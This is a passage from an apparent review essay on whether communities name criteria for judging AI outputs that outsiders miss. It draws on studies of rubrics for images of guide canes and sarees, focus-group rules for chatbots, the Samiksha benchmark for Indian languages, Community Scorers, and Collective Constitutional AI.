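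AlKhamissi and colleagues chose the benchmarks by hand and do not claim that the selection is representative. Their classification also rests on judgment and is not entirely consistent. They criticise BBQ, a test for stereotypes, for leaving out social history, but do not mark it as lacking context in their summary. However, a larger review, described in *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026), broadly supports their findings. It covered 105 benchmarks and found that they concentrate on majority populations, dominant languages and national categories, so they would cover small communities poorly even if every question were sound.

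AlKhamissi and colleagues propose, among other remedies, treating the nation as only one layer of identity, checking rubrics against local interpretations, and recording disagreements instead of settling them by majority vote. They also want social scientists to co-lead every stage. One example they give of partial progress is SEACrowd, a collection of language data with more than 400 contributors from Southeast Asia. A designer could fix most of the six faults and still compare results across countries. Moral simplification is the hardest to fix, because a test that replaced ratings with long stories would be difficult to score the same way in every country.

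### What a failed instrument proves

A failed invariance test counts against a particular set of questions in particular groups. It cannot prove that no outsider's questionnaire could work, since some questions pass. Khan and colleagues say that their results do not make evaluations of cultural alignment "fundamentally invalid". They recommend that researchers publish their plans before a test, so that they cannot pick the most striking result afterwards, and invite others to try to overturn their findings by changing the format. Kabir and colleagues found that models matched cultures better when they did not have to choose from fixed answers, which also suggests that the questionnaire itself is part of the problem.

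Johnson (2026) tries to build a better instrument in *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Sydney. Google's 2022 model PaLM had responded differently when asked how important religion was in its life and how unimportant it was. For the new benchmark, Johnson therefore asks each question from the World Values Survey in several wordings, averages the results, and corrects for the model's bias toward particular answer options. Johnson then compares the model's whole spread of answers with the spread in each country, which distinguishes a country where opinion is divided from one where everybody is lukewarm.

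This reduces noise in the model's answers but doesn't account for differences in how people use the scale. If Japanese respondents choose the midpoint out of habit, a model that matches their answers perfectly will have learned the habit along with the values. Researchers would need vignettes or interviews with the respondents to separate the two. Until they do this in a given country, a developer cannot tell how much of what her model learned there is values and how much is habit.

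The possibility of a better questionnaire therefore gives some support to defenders of outside frameworks, but it does not justify relying on the current questionnaires. The people writing a better one would still need somebody to tell them which questions were missing.

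## Whether communities name criteria that outsiders miss

Researchers can test whether a community names criteria that outsiders miss by having its members and an outsider write criteria for the same thing, then comparing the lists. Few have done this for AI. The most detailed comparison comes from Johnson and colleagues at Microsoft Research, who compared rubrics for AI-generated pictures from workshops in Britain and India with rubrics that GPT-4o wrote. GPT-4o is a realistic stand-in for an outsider because AI companies commonly use models to write their test rubrics.

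### Six objects and two sets of rubrics

Ten blind and low-vision people in Britain took part in workshops between December 2024 and April 2025, along with nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala, neighbouring states in southern India. Researchers who belonged to these communities helped choose two objects for each. Participants considered ten pictures of each British object or sixteen of each Indian one, and blind participants worked from written descriptions. Everyone said whether each picture could represent the object to the public, and why, and then discussed which features mattered most. The team turned the features that participants agreed on into yes-or-no criteria, and a picture had to meet all of them to pass.

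In all three communities, people mainly asked whether the object would work and whether anyone could mistake it for something else. Blind participants imagined holding the cane or reading the braille by touch. A guide cane's user holds it diagonally across the body to detect obstacles. Participants were disappointed when one looked like a wooden walking stick, because most people who use them are sighted.

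GPT-4o wrote one rubric for each object from a short prompt. The table compares some of its criteria with what the workshops produced.

| Object | GPT-4o's rubric | The community's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | White, with a red band near the bottom | White sections and no curved handle; no red band required |
| Braille notetaker, a device for reading and writing notes in braille | Has a screen or other visual display | No electronic screen; raised dots in valid braille cells |
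| Pallanguzhi, a board game from Tamil Nadu | Two rows of exactly seven pits | Two or three rows of at least five pits |
| Mridangam, a drum from Tamil Nadu | Two drumheads; minimal carving allowed | A black disc on each drumhead; no intricate patterns |
| Kasavu saree, a garment from Kerala | White or cream with a gold border; cotton or silk | Off-white with a gold border; cotton only |
| Chundan Vallam, a racing boat from Kerala | Long and narrow, with decorations such as flags | Long and narrow, with a plain bow; rowers in pairs, facing the stern |

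GPT-4o did worst on the braille notetaker. Its criteria included a screen, which made the picture wrong because many of these devices have no screen, since their users can't see it. It came closest on the saree, where its criteria differed from the community's mainly by allowing silk. The saree's most distinctive features are its colours, which are easy to see in photographs and describe in words, and this may be why the model got them right.

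In two of the other mistakes, GPT-4o had the facts partly right but treated a common feature as a necessary one. Some canes do have red tape, but it often signals that the user is deafblind, so a rubric that requires it would fail an ordinary cane. Some pallanguzhi boards have seven pits in a row, but others have five or six.

The comparison probably exaggerates what a careful outsider would miss. Johnson and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to generate only one rubric per object, and they gave it no pictures. Its rubrics contained 33 criteria in total and the communities' contained 48, so a few of its omissions may only reflect shorter lists. The people who compared the rubrics also knew which were their own. The criterion calling for a screen on the notetaker was still a mistake, but a sighted person who had spent an afternoon with a braille teacher would not have made it.

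### Whether the rubrics captured what participants meant

A community's rubric can also leave out things its members know. Johnson and colleagues checked their six rubrics by manually applying them to the 84 workshop pictures. The results matched the majority judgement of participants for 90% of the British pictures and 83% of the Indian ones. They caution that they built the rubrics from these same judgements, and that a proper test would need new pictures and new participants.

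The figures are also less impressive than they look, because participants rejected about 60 of the 84 pictures. A rubric that failed every picture would have matched them 71% of the time. The mridangam rubric did fail all sixteen pictures of the drum, including two that most participants accepted, and its agreement was still 88%. It may have failed those two partly because a single fault was enough to fail a picture under the rubric, whereas the Indian participants could answer "needs improvement", which the researchers counted as acceptance. Participants also disagreed with one another about a third of the pictures, so no rubric could have matched every participant.

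Such rubrics would be most useful to developers if a model could apply them. Johnson and colleagues tested GPT-4o as an LLM judge, a language model that scores outputs in place of people. They gave it 300 new pictures, 50 of each object, and its verdicts matched a researcher's for 78 to 88% of the pictures, depending on the object. Most of these pictures were bad too. For the notetaker, GPT-4o's verdicts matched the researcher's for 82% of the pictures, but rejecting every picture would have matched for 92%. The guide cane was the only object for which GPT-4o did better than rejecting every picture.

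The judge applied some criteria well and others very poorly. It agreed with the researcher 98% of the time about whether a cane had white sections, but only 39% of the time about whether braille dots formed valid cells, which is worse than tossing a coin. Many of the criteria it applied badly were highly important to participants. A developer who dropped those criteria to make the judge more reliable would have a rubric much closer to an outsider's.

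People also had trouble applying the written criteria. A second researcher, who had not worked with the participants, applied the same rubrics and agreed with the first only 64% of the time on guide canes, but at least 88% of the time on every other object. One criterion said that the saree must not have "heavy embellishments". The first researcher, who had run the workshop, remembered that participants accepted patterns woven into the gold border and objected only to extra decoration on the body of the saree. The second thought the criterion ruled out any embellishment. The first researcher remembered details from participants that the rubric left out, so an outsider given the community's own list could still misapply it.

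### Rules for chatbots

People can compare criteria for a picture of a drum fairly easily because they can look at a real drum. Much of alignment concerns how a chatbot should behave, and there is no object to check that against. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) compared rules drawn from community discussions with rules that developers had written for three early chatbots: Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. The discussions took place between December 2022 and March 2023, and the rulesets are now mainly of historical interest, but few later projects have made the same comparison.

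Researchers at Google DeepMind recruited 44 people in the United States for eight focus groups, two each for women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. They first asked experts on hateful speech to list themes for each community. A language model then generated conversations on those themes, and the researchers chose six to ten per session that seemed neither plainly harmless nor plainly offensive. Participants rated how appropriate the chatbot's replies were, discussed them for ninety minutes and rated them again. The researchers turned the objections and suggestions into 38 rules and had experts check the wording against what participants had said.

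They then sorted all four sets of rules into ten categories. Some rules fit more than one category, so the percentages below are shares of all the classifications in each set. The table leaves out one minor category, formality.

| Category | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 30% | 38% | 73% | 11% |
| Honest about itself | 16% | 21% | 0% | 11% |
| Helpful | 5% | 17% | 7% | 19% |
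| Impartial | 0% | 4% | 0% | 21% |
| Humble about what it knows | 5% | 4% | 0% | 13% |
| Factual | 2% | 8% | 7% | 11% |
| Considerate | 16% | 4% | 0% | 13% |
| Respects human rights | 11% | 0% | 13% | 0% |
| Defers to people | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The developers had concentrated on preventing harm, while participants wanted impartial, well-sourced answers that acknowledged uncertainty. In one conversation, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship for a doctorate. The chatbot replies that after five years in industry the user no longer counts as underprivileged. A participant in one of the Southeast Asian groups thought the chatbot should have said it couldn't tell and referred the user to someone who could. Another comment was that the answer might discourage a person from pursuing higher education. The reply contains nothing insulting or dangerous, so a developer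 checking for harmful language could easily have approved it.

But Sparrow already had a rule against making assumptions about the user, which covers this reply almost exactly. The participants showed the developers a case where the rule mattered and what harm breaking it might do. Similarly, a rule from the Latino groups barred calling undocumented immigrants "illegal aliens", but the experts had already given "illegals" as an example of dehumanising language before any of the groups met. Well-informed people could therefore anticipate at least some of what participants would say.

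Participants' views on politeness were harder to anticipate. Claude's rules addressed cultural sensitivity mostly by telling the model to avoid offending non-Western audiences. Participants also wanted courtesy, but several insisted that the model should never sacrifice truth for it. One African American participant found an answer about unequal access to computers only partly correct because it left out that states don't provide the same services to Black schools. A developer who thought respect meant avoiding offense might have made that answer even vaguer.

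The table is weaker evidence than these examples. The conversations concerned hurtful speech, so participants had little reason to bring up privacy or the long-term risks of more capable AI, which Claude's rules covered. The researchers had also left out the most offensive conversations, partly to protect participants, which probably reduced the number of rules about harm. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the conversations in advance left gaps. The low figures in the last column therefore don't show that these communities care little about harm or human rights, but they do show that a community's list can also omit criteria, particularly on topics the researchers' examples didn't raise.

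The categories also make the two sides look further apart than they were. Anthropic's researchers proposed "helpful, honest, and harmless" as criteria in 2021, and *Desired behaviors* quotes their explanation that the three words were "simple and memorable" and seemed to capture most of what people want from an aligned AI. Only 19 of the 47 classifications in the communities' set fall under those three headings, but the words are broad enough to include many of the others. For example, a chatbot that invents facts isn't being honest, and misjudging a user's circumstances makes it less helpful. The developers' headings were mostly adequate but lacked detail about what each should include.

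### Criteria that people recognise but struggle to state

Both projects ended with written lists, which may leave out whatever people can recognise but not explain. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) looked for such judgements among 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. Participants wrote prompts for pictures of their own cultures, such as Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore, and commented on the results individually before discussing them in four-hour workshops. The researchers deliberately did not define what makes a representation good. They call their approach "thick", after Geertz's thick description.

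They sorted the comments into five kinds:

- **Incorrectness:** the Lotus Tower, Sri Lanka's tallest structure, has the wrong shape.
- **Missingness:** pictures of Sri Lanka, an island, never include a beach.
- **Specificity:** a sari comes from a different region of India.
- **Coherence:** a scene of the Sinhalese new year combines Tamil clothes with lanterns that look Chinese, or people go boating at a Sikh temple.
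- **Connotation:** every man in a set of pictures of Pakistan has a beard.

Anyone can check the Lotus Tower image against a photograph. Checking the new year scene requires knowing which clothes and lanterns belong together, which an outsider could look up if she suspected a problem. The beards are harder to check because each picture could be accurate by itself. The objection was that the whole set repeated a Western stereotype, which a reviewer who shared the stereotype would probably miss.

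Qadri and colleagues found that participants often noticed a fault in a picture before they could explain it. Several could say only that the picture had a certain "vibe" or "energy". It is therefore risky to treat a community's list of criteria as complete. Discussion helped, because participants pointed out different things in the same picture and learned what to look for next time.

Discussion also showed that some insiders knew little about one another. When people in the Pakistani workshop compared how they celebrated Nauroz, a new year festival, one described ten days of festivities with egg-breaking contests, and another described music and sports. A third had never heard of anyone celebrating it in Lahore or Karachi. A developer who hired the third participant to check pictures of Pakistani festivals would have been relying on an insider who was unfamiliar with how other Pakistanis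 celebrated this one.

The workshops cannot show how much outsiders would have missed, because no outsiders judged the same pictures. Participants predicted that foreigners would mistake stereotypes for accurate portrayals, and one admitted that he would be biased himself if asked to judge pictures of Africa. Their prediction seems likely, but the workshops did not test it. Qadri and colleagues also do not say which of the five kinds of fault an ordinary benchmark could detect.

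One of their examples suggests that a criterion set by outsiders can still apply to a community when its content has to change. A woman from Kashmir noticed that the model's pictures of women in hijabs seemed intended to show diversity. Muslims are the majority in Kashmir, so she found the pictures monotonous, and she also wanted to see Muslims without hijabs and women of other religions. She didn't reject diversity as a goal, but the model had represented it with the minorities of another country. A developer who knew Kashmir's population figures could have corrected at least part of the mistake.

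### Criteria about who runs the system

All the criteria so far concern what an AI system produces. When researchers ask a broader question, people also name criteria that no output could satisfy. *Co-Defining Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Priorities for First Nations People* (Lovo, 2026) describes a one-day gathering in Winnipeg, Canada. About 70 people from First Nations communities and from health and disability organisations discussed disability, digital health and AI at five roundtables. The organisers had spent about a year planning it by visiting First Nations leaders, Elders, health workers and community members.

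Some of the resulting priorities would appear on most AI companies' lists, including privacy and freedom from bias. Others concerned whether people could use the technology at all, including internet dead zones, access to devices and transport to appointments. Participants also spoke of trust and relationships, and wanted AI to support human care, not replace it. Finally, they wanted data sovereignty, a people's right to govern data about them and its use, with rules specific to each Nation.

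Suppose a health chatbot gives a patient in northern Manitoba accurate, courteous advice about her diabetes. The reply could get full marks on a rubric even if a company in another country kept her records, or if the clinic had dismissed the nurse she trusted when it installed the chatbot. Rewording the rubric would not help, because neither fact appears in the reply. The workshops on canes and sarees could not have produced criteria about such facts either, because the researchers asked only what a picture should look like.

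The format of the gathering may also have influenced these results. One roundtable was about the ethical use of AI and another about digital access and cultural safety, so these subjects were likely to appear among the findings, although the organisers had consulted First Nations communities before the event. The findings come from facilitators' summaries and reflections and from notes that participants checked, without recordings or personal details, so they can't show whether Elders and younger people wanted different things.

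A well-informed outsider could have predicted much of this. *Our Data, Our Truths, Our Voice* (Sinclair, Waruk and colleagues, 2024) reports that in March 2022 the chiefs of Manitoba's 63 First Nations had already ordered a strategy for governing their data. Indigenous technologists raise similar concerns elsewhere. *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* (Nichols, 2026) covers a gathering at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, on how to build AI without extracting data from communities. The participants in Winnipeg also mentioned AI literacy. *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence in digital health for Indigenous populations*, a literature review, finds repeated calls for training so that communities can help develop and govern these systems.

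A developer could therefore learn from a library that data governance matters to First Nations in Manitoba, but not what a particular Nation would decide about her chatbot. The Nation might refuse to share any records, share them for diabetes care but not for training models, or share them freely after a year's trial. There may be no decision for an outsider to discover until the Nation has considered the proposal.

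### Whether better-informed outsiders or newer models could close the gap

Better information would probably correct most of the factual mistakes. None of these studies gave the task to a knowledgeable human outsider, such as a sighted braille teacher or a British musician who plays the mridangam, so nobody knows how much of the difference would remain. The teacher would know about braille cells and the musician about the black discs. Both would have learned these things from the community without having to belong to it.

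Newer models can also correct some of the mistakes. GPT-4o's rubric for the mridangam left out the black discs, and none of the drums that Johnson and colleagues generated with the image models DALL·E 3, Flux and Stable Diffusion had them. GPT Image-1, the most recent image model they tried, drew ten drums, and five met all the community's criteria, including the discs. It also drew nine acceptable guide canes out of ten and eight acceptable pallanguzhi boards. Its sarees had the right colours and material but often lacked the pleats and drape, so only three passed. None of its racing boats passed. Models have improved a great deal since then, and a model that can search for information before writing a rubric would be unlikely to repeat the mistake about the screen.

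Progress may be slower on criteria that people usually leave unsaid. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes explicit criteria from implicit ones, and finds that LLM judges still differ systematically from human experts on the implicit cultural ones. This is consistent with the South Asian workshops, where participants relied on knowledge they had seldom put into words. A model can learn an unstated norm from many examples of people following it, but small communities may not have published enough examples.

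Customs also change, sometimes faster than the written record. One Indian participant said that covering the head was part of Punjabi culture in her mother's time, but that she no longer saw women in the villages do it. A Pakistani participant thought a picture looked like Pakistan in the 1970s. A model trained on decades of photographs and books could contain a great deal of information about Punjab that is out of date, and the people who live there are likely to notice first.

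Better information helps least when several answers are accurate and the community prefers one of them. A braille notetaker can have either a braille keyboard or a QWERTY one. The blind participants consistently preferred pictures with a braille keyboard, because it emphasises touch and fits their campaign for more public spending on accessible technology. Johnson and colleagues argue that communities should make such choices even when a model can describe the object perfectly. A model trained on enough campaign literature might predict this choice, but the prediction would not commit the community's members to it, and they could change their minds when the campaign ended.

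The researchers' rubric, however, accepts either keyboard. The preference that best illustrates their case for participation did not become a criterion, so a developer with only the rubric would not learn of it. Asking a community what it wants does not ensure that the test includes its wishes, even when the researchers are sympathetic and some belong to the community.

Johnson and colleagues suggest a cheaper procedure for developers who can't hold workshops for thousands of communities. A model drafts the rubric and a few community members check it. If the draft is badly wrong, the developer organises a fuller consultation. This would work well for mistakes in what the draft says. A blind reviewer would immediately cross out the screen on the notetaker. She would be less likely to notice that the draft never mentions which keyboard blind people prefer, or who keeps the notes a user types,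 because nothing in it would prompt her to think about either.

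## Whether community criteria change the verdict on an AI system

Community criteria make a practical difference only if they change which system scores highest, which outputs reach users, or how a model behaves after training on them. Suppose a community's rubric and an outsider's share no criteria, but the chatbots that do well on one also do well on the other. A developer choosing between chatbots would pick the same one with either rubric, and could reasonably skip the workshops.

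### Ranking chatbots in eleven Indian languages

Samiksha is the broadest attempt to find out whether community criteria change the verdict on an AI system. Karya, an Indian organisation that pays people from poor and rural areas to produce data for AI, launched it in 2025 because many AI tests had little to do with how people use AI. Its partners were Microsoft Research India and the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that promotes public involvement in AI.

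For *Samiksha*, Bhat, Hamna and colleagues first interviewed 14 civil society organisations that work with Indian communities on health, law, finance or education. Half of the organisations already ran chatbots. The researchers turned the interview notes into topics, such as maternal health and workplace rights, and Karya paid native speakers to write questions they would want to ask about them. One person had diabetes and didn't feel like taking medication. Another worked for a company that had never put a salary in the contract. Language experts rejected questions that were too generic or sounded like exam questions, which left 23,785 in eleven languages, including Indian English.

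Seventeen models answered the questions, but people judged only 14, because the other three had obvious faults, such as repeating the prompt or writing Indian languages in the Latin alphabet. The judges were also native speakers paid by Karya, and they scored each answer from 1 to 3 on four criteria. For content and for language, they gave a 3 to an answer with none of the listed faults, a 2 to an answer with one, and a 1 to an answer with more. They also rated how far they would trust the answer and how well it reflected their local context. The overall score is the average of the four ratings. For example, if an answer is too long (2) but well written (3), and the judge would trust it only after checking (2) and thinks it partly reflects her local context (2), it scores (2 + 3 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 2.25.

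Four language models then scored answers by the same criteria. They put GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, in first place, but the people put it last.

Bhat and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure the overall agreement between the LLM judges' ranking of the models and the people's ranking. Tau is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. Here tau was 0.27. Fourteen models make 91 pairs, so about 58 pairs were in the same order and 33 were not, since (58 − 33) / 91 ≈ 0.27. GPT-5 accounts for 13 of the 33, because it was first in one ranking and last in the other. Without it, tau would be about (58 − 20) / 78 ≈ 0.49, so the LLM judges and the people disagreed about GPT-5 far more than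 about the other models.

The scores people gave were also close together. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Instruct, averaged 2.68, and GPT-5 averaged 0.25 less. Since the overall score averages four criteria, GPT-5 lost about one more point per answer, which is noticeable. Most models were much closer to one another. The standard deviation across models was 0.06, or about one point in every four answers, so the order in the middle of the table means little. When two people judged the same answers, their scores produced the same top three but differed somewhat for the models in the middle.

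The LLM judges scored GPT-5 (2.78) and Qwen3-235B-Instruct (2.77) almost equally, but people scored the Qwen model highest and GPT-5 lowest. A developer who relied on the LLM judges could not have told which of the two people preferred. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones, so the ranking doesn't show which chatbot to use now. Newer LLM judges may also give scores closer to people's.

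### The judge or the format

Samiksha also had people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. This changed GPT-5's position almost completely.

| Who judged | GPT-5's rank, scoring one answer at a time | GPT-5's rank, comparing two answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 14th of 14 | 2nd of 14 |
| LLM judges | 1st of 17 | 1st of 14 |

In the comparisons, people ranked GPT-5 second overall, behind Google's Gemma 3, and first in Kannada and Telugu. In the other format, they ranked it last. Bhat and colleagues suggest that GPT-5's answers contain language patterns that LLM judges favour and people don't. That may be true, but it cannot explain why people's own rankings differed between the two formats.

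The scoring form may explain some of it. GPT-5's answers tended to be long and full of jargon and abbreviations, with little advice that an Indian user could act on. Someone working through a list of faults would tick "too long" and "bad choice of words", and each tick can lower the score by a point however useful the rest of the answer is, whereas someone comparing two answers can decide that the longer one is still more helpful. Bhat and colleagues did not test this explanation, but a researcher could do so fairly easily by asking people to compare answers of equal length.

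The format also affected how good the answers seemed overall. When people scored answers one at a time, the average was 2.57 out of 3, which suggests that most had few faults. When people compared answers, they could also choose "both bad", which they did 24% of the time, or "both good", which they did less than 1% of the time. A developer could use the first result to claim that chatbots serve Indian users well and the second to claim the opposite.

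Samiksha is weaker evidence about community criteria than its headline result suggests. The people and the LLM judges used the same rubric, so comparing them tests the effect of changing who applies the criteria, not the effect of changing the criteria. To isolate the effect of the criteria, researchers would need to have the same people score the same answers twice, once with a community's rubric and once with a developer's.

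The LLM judges were at a particular disadvantage on local context because they received only the question and the answer. Bhat and colleagues did not expect them to judge cultural relevance meaningfully, yet the LLM judges gave it their highest average score of the four criteria, 2.72. Human ratings differed most between models on this criterion, with a gap of 0.30 between the best and the worst. When one Bengali speaker asked why paying an electricity bill online saves money, the chatbot recommended payment services used in Bangladesh. The mistake is understandable, since Bengali is spoken in both India and Bangladesh and the prompt didn't give the user's location, but someone in Kolkata would notice it immediately.

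An earlier pilot shows that judges can disagree about individual answers and still agree about which model is best. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), Hamna, Bhat and colleagues tested three models on health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Two LLM judges' scores correlated at 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with people's scores. Yet when people and LLM judges scored answers one at a time, they ranked the three models in broadly the same order. This would reassure a developer who only wanted to pick a model, but not a patient, who reads one answer and may get one that the LLM judge wrongly approved.

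Bhat and colleagues also found that people's judgments can change an LLM judge's verdict. They showed two of the judges examples of answers that two people had scored and agreed on. With these examples, one judge's rank correlation (tau) with the human ranking rose by 80%, and GPT-5 fell from first place to sixth. The judge's ranking still differed from the human one, but using examples was much cheaper than having people score every answer.

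### What became of the organisations' advice

The researchers wrote the rubrics themselves, based on what the civil society organisations had told them. In the pilot, they had hoped that five organisations would supply questions and criteria for judging the answers. The organisations mostly offered stories and general advice, which the researchers condensed into clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, four criteria that a developer outside these communities could have written without interviewing anyone.

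The advice was more distinctive than the headings. One organisation described a woman whose family opposed her taking a training course. It thought a chatbot should take the family's position into account, rather than simply telling her that the choice was hers and that she should avoid her family. Organisations also wanted chatbots to ask for missing details before answering, because people seldom explain their whole situation at first.

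The later test could hardly give a chatbot credit for asking a follow-up question. Each model was prompted to answer the question in no more than 400 words, and the user never replied. A model that asked a diabetic what medication she had been taking would probably have lost a point for not fully answering. Bhat and colleagues recognise that a follow-up question would sometimes have been the better response. One Kannada speaker, for example, asked what the health centre in "our village" offered without naming the village. They plan to test such cases separately.

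The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* gives an example of what local advice can add. A woman writes in a mixture of Hindi and English that her husband sometimes hits her. She doesn't want to send him to jail, and asks what she can do to stay safe. A chatbot replies in English that a law against domestic violence lets her complain to a protection officer or apply to a magistrate. A better reply, based on a helpline counsellor's experience, would ask in the same mixture of languages whether she wants to talk to someone first, and give her the number of a confidential helpline. Another, informed by legal organisations, would explain that a court can order her husband not to harm her, which is different from sending him to jail.

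The first and last replies point to much the same legal remedy, so they might score equally on a test of legal accuracy, even though only the last one addresses her fear. The example shows how a verdict could change, but not how often this happens, because it comes from an essay and not from the scored results.

After the scoring, the team held workshops with 11 experts from six organisations, and some of their criteria would reverse an ordinary rubric's verdict. The health experts did not want a chatbot to suggest yoga or home treatments alongside urgent advice to see a doctor, because people afraid of a diagnosis might try those first and put off going. They would therefore mark down an answer that a rubric rewarding completeness would favour. An expert from Nagaland, in India's north-east, noticed that chatbots recommended courses in digital technology, while many young people there hoped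 to move to a big city and train in beauty and spa work. The finance experts objected that answers assumed access to a bank, when many of the people they worked with borrowed informally.

These criteria emerged too late to affect the rankings. Several organisations in the pilot told the researchers that they could not speak for users.

### Teaching a model one community's preferences

A written rubric can leave out much of what people recognise but struggle to put into words. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), by researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere, describes an attempt to do without one. A Community Scorer is a model that learns from examples how a particular community wants pictures to portray it. The researchers built one for each of three organisations, which are for blind and low-vision people in Kenya, people of short stature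 in Kenya, and people with dwarfism in the United States.

They proceeded like this:

1. Each organisation collected 400 real photographs of its community and sorted them into themes that mattered to its members, such as education or employment. It described every photograph in words and marked the important details.
2. The researchers took 100 of these descriptions and gave each to three image models, which produced 300 pictures of varying quality. They tried to replace the most offensive ones, such as a picture of a blind person in a blindfold, before anyone in the community saw them.
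3. A community lead, whom the organisation had put in charge of the project, rated each picture from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good).
4. The researchers used 70% of the ratings to fine-tune Phi-4, a small Microsoft model that accepts pictures and text. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. They used the remaining 30% to choose the best version.
5. They wrote 40 new prompts for each community, such as "A blind person cooking", and generated new pictures. The lead rated these too, and the researchers compared the ratings with the scorer's.

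The leads gave a single overall rating because they had found it hard to separate how a picture portrayed people from how well the model had drawn it. They also could not consistently rank different faults, such as making a disabled adult look like a child and leaving out the disability.

The lead of the Kenyan organisation for blind people, which represents more than 3,000 learners, spent three months consulting others, including through a workshop with 16 people and visits to schools around the country. The lead wanted pictures of blind students with their hands correctly placed on a device, working alongside sighted classmates, partly because many Kenyans think that educating blind children is pointless. Such a picture could get a high rating even if the device was slightly wrong. The British workshops on braille notetakers produced a rubric that failed any picture with invalid braille,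 although those participants were judging pictures of objects, not people. A developer who applied the British rubric in Kenya might reject pictures that the Kenyan lead would welcome.

The table gives Kendall's tau between the lead's ratings of the new pictures and four automatic scores. CLIPScore and LLaVAScore are general measures of how well a picture matches its prompt.

| Community | Community Scorer | LLaVAScore | CLIPScore | Phi-4 without the community's ratings |
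|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind and low-vision people, Kenya | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| People of short stature, Kenya | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.02 | −0.06 |
| People with dwarfism, United States | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

The near-zero figures in the last two columns are good evidence that a community's criteria can change the verdict. A developer who chose pictures by CLIPScore would learn almost nothing about which ones the Kenyan lead for people of short stature preferred. A picture can match its prompt perfectly and still portray someone in a way that people like her dislike.

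The evidence that a community needs its own scorer is weaker. LLaVAScore, the best general measure overall, captured some of what the leads wanted without using any of their ratings. The Community Scorers did better in all three communities, but no difference was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making three comparisons. Because each extra comparison adds another chance of a fluke result, they required a p-value below about 0.017 instead of the usual 0.05, and the lowest was 0.03. The result is inconclusive because, with only 90 to 120 test pictures per community, the study could easily have missed a real advantage.

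The scorers' accuracy also depends on how consistent the leads are. The Kenyan lead for blind people rated some of the pictures again six months later, and the two sets of ratings had an agreement of 0.54, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That community's scorer reached only 0.24 with the lead on the new pictures. It had room to improve, but it should not be expected to predict the lead's ratings much better than the lead's own earlier ratings do. The lead changed some ratings deliberately, having become stricter about details such as implausible guide dogs. Whether one person should rate for a whole community is a separate problem.

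The researchers then used the scorers as filters that kept only pictures with a predicted rating of at least 4. Phi-4 without community ratings let through 95 to 100% of all pictures, good or bad, so it was useless as a filter. The Community Scorers let through 20 to 50% of pictures the leads had rated 1 or 2, and 69 to 90% of those rated 4 or 5. Suppose there are 50 good pictures and 50 bad ones, and a scorer keeps 80% of the good and 40% of the bad. Users would see 40 good pictures and 20 bad ones. The share of bad pictures would fall from a half to a third, but the scorer would also remove ten good pictures.

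The filter improves what users see, but the comparison makes the scorers look somewhat better than they are. The researchers report filtering results against the untrained Phi-4 but not against LLaVAScore, which might also have removed many bad pictures. A filter of this kind also gives no reasons for its scores. A blind person can read a rubric and object that it requires a screen, but if a model returns only a 2, she needs someone to describe enough rejected pictures for her to guess what lowers the score.

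### Training a chatbot on principles from the public

A filter can only select from outputs a model already produces, so community criteria can have a deeper effect if developers use them in training. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried this with criteria from members of the American public. They believed it was the first experiment of its kind.

Huang and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, built on a method called Constitutional AI. In this method, the developer writes a list of principles, or constitution, and a model uses them to choose between pairs of possible responses. Further training then makes the preferred kind of response more likely. Anthropic had written such a constitution for its chatbot Claude, drawing partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The researchers wanted to know what would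 happen if the public wrote one.

The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who had already heard of generative AI and who broadly matched the population in age, sex, income and region. On a website called Polis, participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, a third of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant suggestions, which left 275 statements.

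Some removals were substantive. The researchers removed the statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because a model could not do so regardless of its constitution. As at the First Nations gathering in Winnipeg, people asked for something the method could not deliver.

The researchers sorted participants into two groups by voting pattern and scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement, rather than keeping the most popular statements overall. If 90% of one group and 85% of the other agree, the score is 0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 0.77. If 95% of one group and 40% of the other agree, the score is only 0.38, even though about 77% of all participants would agree if the first group were twice as large. The researchers kept statements that scored above about 0.72, which gave them 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. They then merged similar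 statements and reworded them as instructions for choosing a response.

Huang and colleagues counted roughly half of the concepts in the two constitutions as shared. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and impartiality, much as the focus groups in *STELA* had. It also included guidance for the chatbot to be understanding of people with disabilities and adaptable to their needs, while Anthropic's had no specific focus on accessibility. More than half of the public's principles encouraged something good, such as friendliness, whereas Anthropic's focused more on avoiding harm.

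Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for the company's) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Ratings from people who chatted with both showed no significant difference in helpfulness. On harmlessness, the company's model led by 22 rating points, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

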